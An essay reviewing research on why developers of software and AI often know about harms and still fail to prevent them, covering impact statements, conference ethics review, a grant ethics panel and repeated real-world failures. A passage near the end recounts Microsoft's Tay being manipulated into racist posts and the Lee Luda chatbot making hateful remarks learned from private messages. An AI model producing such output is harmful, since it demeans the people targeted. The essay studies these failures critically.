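In *Security and Privacy Software Creators' Perspectives on Unintended Consequences*, Sri Ramulu, Schmitt and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 people who make products such as secure messengers, private browsers and password managers. The interviewees wanted to protect their users and knew about many of their products' problems. One acknowledged that people with visual impairments could not use the desktop version of a messenger. The chief executive of a password manager company planned a feature that would let managers see which websites their employees logged into, and said it "may be misused for surveillance of employees".

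That chief executive had the authority to leave the feature out, but may have had a commercial reason to add it, since most of the product's users worked for companies. A privacy engineer at a browser company could see ethical risks, but said that staff did not have the "organizational buy-in to stop a feature from rolling out".

Developers seemed more willing to act when a harm resembled the security problems they already worked on. An encrypted email service makes new users wait before they can send messages, because spammers exploit its anonymous accounts. A program that detects stalkerware (software for secretly monitoring someone's phone) does not delete it automatically, because an abuser might notice and become violent.

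A sample of fourteen people, recruited mostly through personal and professional contacts, cannot show how common any of this is. The participants may also have exaggerated how much they thought about ethics, but that makes their accounts of leaving known problems alone more believable, since they had no reason to make those up.

### When a conference required foresight

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring authors to describe the possible effects of their work on society, good and bad. For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, which NeurIPS allowed if the authors could foresee no particular application. Opting out was more common among theoretical papers (25%) than applied ones (2%).

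Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the statements and counted how many discussed various topics. These are some of the results:

| Topic | Statements, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 90 |
| Bias and fairness | 72 |
| Robustness and reliability | 64 |
| Privacy | 58 |
| Environment | 30 |
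| Jobs and productivity | 19 |
| Media, including misinformation and deepfakes | 18 |

These figures include benefits as well as harms. Efficiency, the most common topic, is mainly a technical quality, and authors did not always explain how it would affect anyone. Some statements praised the work at length and ended with a sentence of warning. Authors who discussed media focused on misinformation, although the first pornographic deepfakes had attracted wide attention almost three years earlier.

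NeurIPS gave authors little reason to do better, because it told them it would not reject a paper solely for its impact statement. Authors also wrote the statement after they had done the research. One of Do and colleagues' interviewees complained that such statements make people think about consequences "when they are writing" and not "when they are designing studies". Nanayakkara and colleagues cite a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had spent less than two hours on the statement.

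The published statements cannot show how often the rule changed research. A researcher who abandoned a project because of the rule would have had no paper to publish, and one who changed a method might not have mentioned the change.

There also seems to be no study that compares the statements with later events to see which predictions came true. The nearest is perhaps *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which uses 1,901 AI incidents to examine what companies disclose, not what researchers predicted. The NeurIPS statements would suit such a study because they are public and researchers wrote them before the outcomes were known. The longest, at 4,337 words, is in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3. It listed fraudulent student essays among the possible misuses, and these became a widespread problem after the company released ChatGPT in 2022. One correct item in a long list is weak evidence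 of accuracy, but it shows that a company can foresee a harm and still go ahead, which may be justified if the benefits are greater.

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after a year. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) replaced it with a checklist of questions about responsible research, including whether authors had discussed any negative effects on society. They said authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. Under a recent version, printed in *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026), the conference will reject any paper that leaves out the checklist, but answering "No" or "N/A" is generally not a reason for rejection.

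An author can therefore meet the requirement without considering any harm. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) answers "N/A" to the question about effects on society, and explains that it discusses benefits but not negative effects or misuse. That answer may be reasonable for a tool that helps people understand how neural networks train. But much the same answer from the developers of a face-swapping program would also have met the requirement, unless a reviewer objected.

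### What happens after a reviewer objects

Reviewers at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, can tick a box to flag an ethical concern. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) identified 1,857 flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn, and found later versions of 446. They compared each later version with the flagged one to see whether the authors had dealt with the concern.

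In 217 cases (49%), Nishi and colleagues saw no relevant change. In another 153 (34%), the authors had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a discussion of harms. In the other 76 (17%), they had changed the research methods or procedures, for example by removing identifying information or restricting access to the data. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version.

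The 17% doesn't measure how often foresight works. The study leaves out authors who abandoned a project because of a flag, and those whose papers ICLR accepted, who may have been more willing to make changes. But some of the 76 might have made the same changes without a flag. Some flags were probably mistaken, in which case the authors were right to leave their research alone. Still, most authors in the study did not change what they had done, even after a specific warning about their own project, which is more than a reader gets from a case study.

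### When funding depended on it

By the time a reviewer sees a paper, the researchers have usually collected the data and built the system. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes how Stanford University tried reviewing projects earlier, through an Ethics and Society Review for an internal AI grant programme. Applicants state the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel from several disciplines then reads the proposals that the programme wants to fund, and the researchers do not get their money until the review is finished.

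The second part of the statement, on reducing the risks, was added because early applicants had named possible harms and then argued that they were unlikely. The panel now expects applicants to address the harms in their design. For example, one team planned an AI tutor that would try to keep students engaged for as long as possible. The panel pointed out that the software might learn to focus on the students least likely to drop out and neglect poorer ones. The team promised to test the tutor with varied groups of students and consult experts on fairness in education. When the panel asked whether schools might use the tutor to replace teachers, the team also promised to design it for classrooms with a teacher present.

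In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals and asked for further responses on 16 of them. It eventually supported them all. Of the 35 smaller projects, the panel warned the researchers on 26 about at least one issue they had not raised. In a survey of the lead researchers on these smaller projects, 58% of respondents said the review had influenced their project's design.

The interviews suggest a smaller effect. Of 16 researchers, four could name a specific change, and two of these described significant ones. One engineering team, which had planned to study well-being in buildings, was considering making privacy its main research question. Six others expected the review to affect their project but were too early in the work to say how. Five reported no change, and the last said that the panel's concerns were about data the project had already collected.

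Four out of 16 is a decent result for a process that required about a page of writing, particularly as many of the projects carried little risk. However, the researchers were describing their own behaviour, and Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group. Some of the researchers had applied to the programme because of the ethics review, so they may have been unusually willing to change. Nobody had yet checked whether teams kept their promises. Still, the timing and the money probably both helped, since a researcher can change a plan much more easily than a finished experiment and has a good reason to answer a panel that is holding up a grant.

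### Hazards that people already knew about

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that lack of foresight is often not the main problem. It reviews research on disasters such as Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle, and argues that these were not freak accidents, because people inside the organisations knew about the hazards but social, political and economic pressures kept the organisations from acting. Several engineers repeatedly warned that launching Challenger in cold weather was dangerous, but could not stop the launch.

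More recently, Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a test which showed that a rise in interest rates could badly damage the bank. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and collapsed. A longer list of possible dangers would not have helped, because the bank had already identified this one.

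Kroll and colleagues find the same conditions in AI companies, including constant rush, rewards for releasing products, and managers who do not want bad news. They propose that companies decide in advance how they will respond to a warning. Companies that run large websites already do this for breakdowns. Engineers and managers agree on how much failure is acceptable, and the company delays new features if a service exceeds that limit. Managers can overrule the limit, but they have to do so openly and explain why afterwards.

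That arrangement works partly because a website's owner loses money when the site is down. A company may lose nothing when its product harms strangers, and Kroll and colleagues accept that regulators or other outsiders may then have to provide the incentive.

The argument that poor foresight is not to blame is incomplete because it relies on famous disasters, which were chosen for their outcome. Somebody in almost any large organisation is worried about something, so investigators who look for an ignored warning after a disaster will often find one.

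Some of their own examples also involve people who failed to see the danger. The developers of an American healthcare algorithm worried about racial bias but missed how it could arise in their own design. They used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020) puts more emphasis on the difficulty of foreseeing harms, and discusses what tools could help people anticipate them.

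Incentives start to matter before people have a job. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, nearly all from universities that required some ethics teaching. Of the six job considerations listed, pay ranked first and ethical concerns ranked last. Among those who had applied to a company involved in something that concerned them, 55% said learning about it made them less likely to apply there. The survey was small and does not show what these students would have done without the teaching, but it suggests that many people can recognise an ethical problem and still feel they cannot afford to act on it.

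### Two failures that happened twice

If people usually ignore known hazards, a company could repeat a famous failure that it has every reason to know about. In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend as gorillas. Google apologised and stopped the software from using the label. In September 2021 Facebook apologised after an automatic message asked people who had watched a video featuring Black men whether they wanted to keep seeing videos about "Primates".

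Someone at Facebook almost certainly knew about the Google case, because it had been international news. But it seems unlikely that the company deliberately disregarded it. Google's fix was crude but easy, and Facebook could have copied it by blocking a few labels. Anyone there who had thought of the earlier case would have had little reason not to.

It seems more likely that the people who built the feature knew about the Google case but did not think of it. They were recommending videos, not organising photographs, and Gick and Holyoak found that people often fail to use a story they remember well. This is a guess, since Facebook published no detailed account of its decisions. If it is right, the company needed a routine test more than better knowledge of past cases. Kroll and colleagues quote an aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood", meaning that each item records an earlier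 accident. A pre-release check of how the software labelled Black people would have applied the lesson of the Google case, even if the person running it had never heard of Alciné.

Kroll and colleagues also mention the Google case, but they use it to argue for more diverse teams, because people from different backgrounds notice different hazards. This is sensible, but it doesn't address whether researchers have an incentive to act on the hazards they notice.

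The second pair of failures involved chatbots. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. The company said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this attack. In December 2020 Scatter Lab, a South Korean start-up, released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the personality of a 20-year-old student. Luda made hateful remarks about lesbians, Black people and disabled people, and Scatter Lab suspended it about three weeks after release.

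Scatter Lab had expected users to abuse its chatbot, Luda, and had blocked certain words beforehand. But Luda and Tay went wrong for different reasons. Tay repeated and learned from what strangers said to it in public, whereas Luda had learned from private messages between real people. A developer who learned from Tay not to let strangers teach a chatbot could still have produced Luda. The more useful lesson was that a chatbot can repeat any prejudice in the text it learns from, whoever wrote it.

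So the chatbot may have made hateful remarks because Scatter Lab did not draw a general enough lesson from the earlier case. The company's use of the messages looks more like disregard for privacy. It had collected them through another app without proper consent, for which South Korea's privacy regulator fined it in 2021. It did not need a precedent to know that the messages were private.

Both companies changed their approach after their own failures. Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, avoided subjects such as politics and religion, and Scatter Lab brought Luda back in 2022 with new safeguards. Researchers told Do and colleagues that they had also changed their work after something went wrong with it.

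### Whether awareness is still necessary

Sri Ramulu and colleagues conclude that developers need to anticipate harms to prevent them, but that anticipating them is often not enough. On this view, teaching people about past cases is worthwhile even if most of those people do nothing, because no one can decide to prevent a harm they haven't thought of.

This is mostly right, though people can sometimes prevent a harm without foreseeing it, as the engineers who fitted the Therac-20's interlocks did. But it is hard to design an interlock against a harm such as political hostility, because it is not clear what the machine should be prevented from doing.

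People who do not design a technology can also foresee its harms and press for changes. Massachusetts officials could threaten to stop buying Windows. Stanford's panel raised problems that researchers had missed, and could recommend against funding their work. Past cases may therefore do more good when supervisors, funders and buyers study them than when only researchers do, because these people can impose consequences on those who ignore a warning.

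One researcher interviewed by Do and colleagues wanted a collection of "common problems" from the past, and some who went through Stanford's review suggested compiling a list of issues from earlier projects. A university with a similar review could test whether past cases help. It could give them to a randomly chosen half of its applicants and, separately, to half of its review panels, then check a year later which projects had changed their designs.
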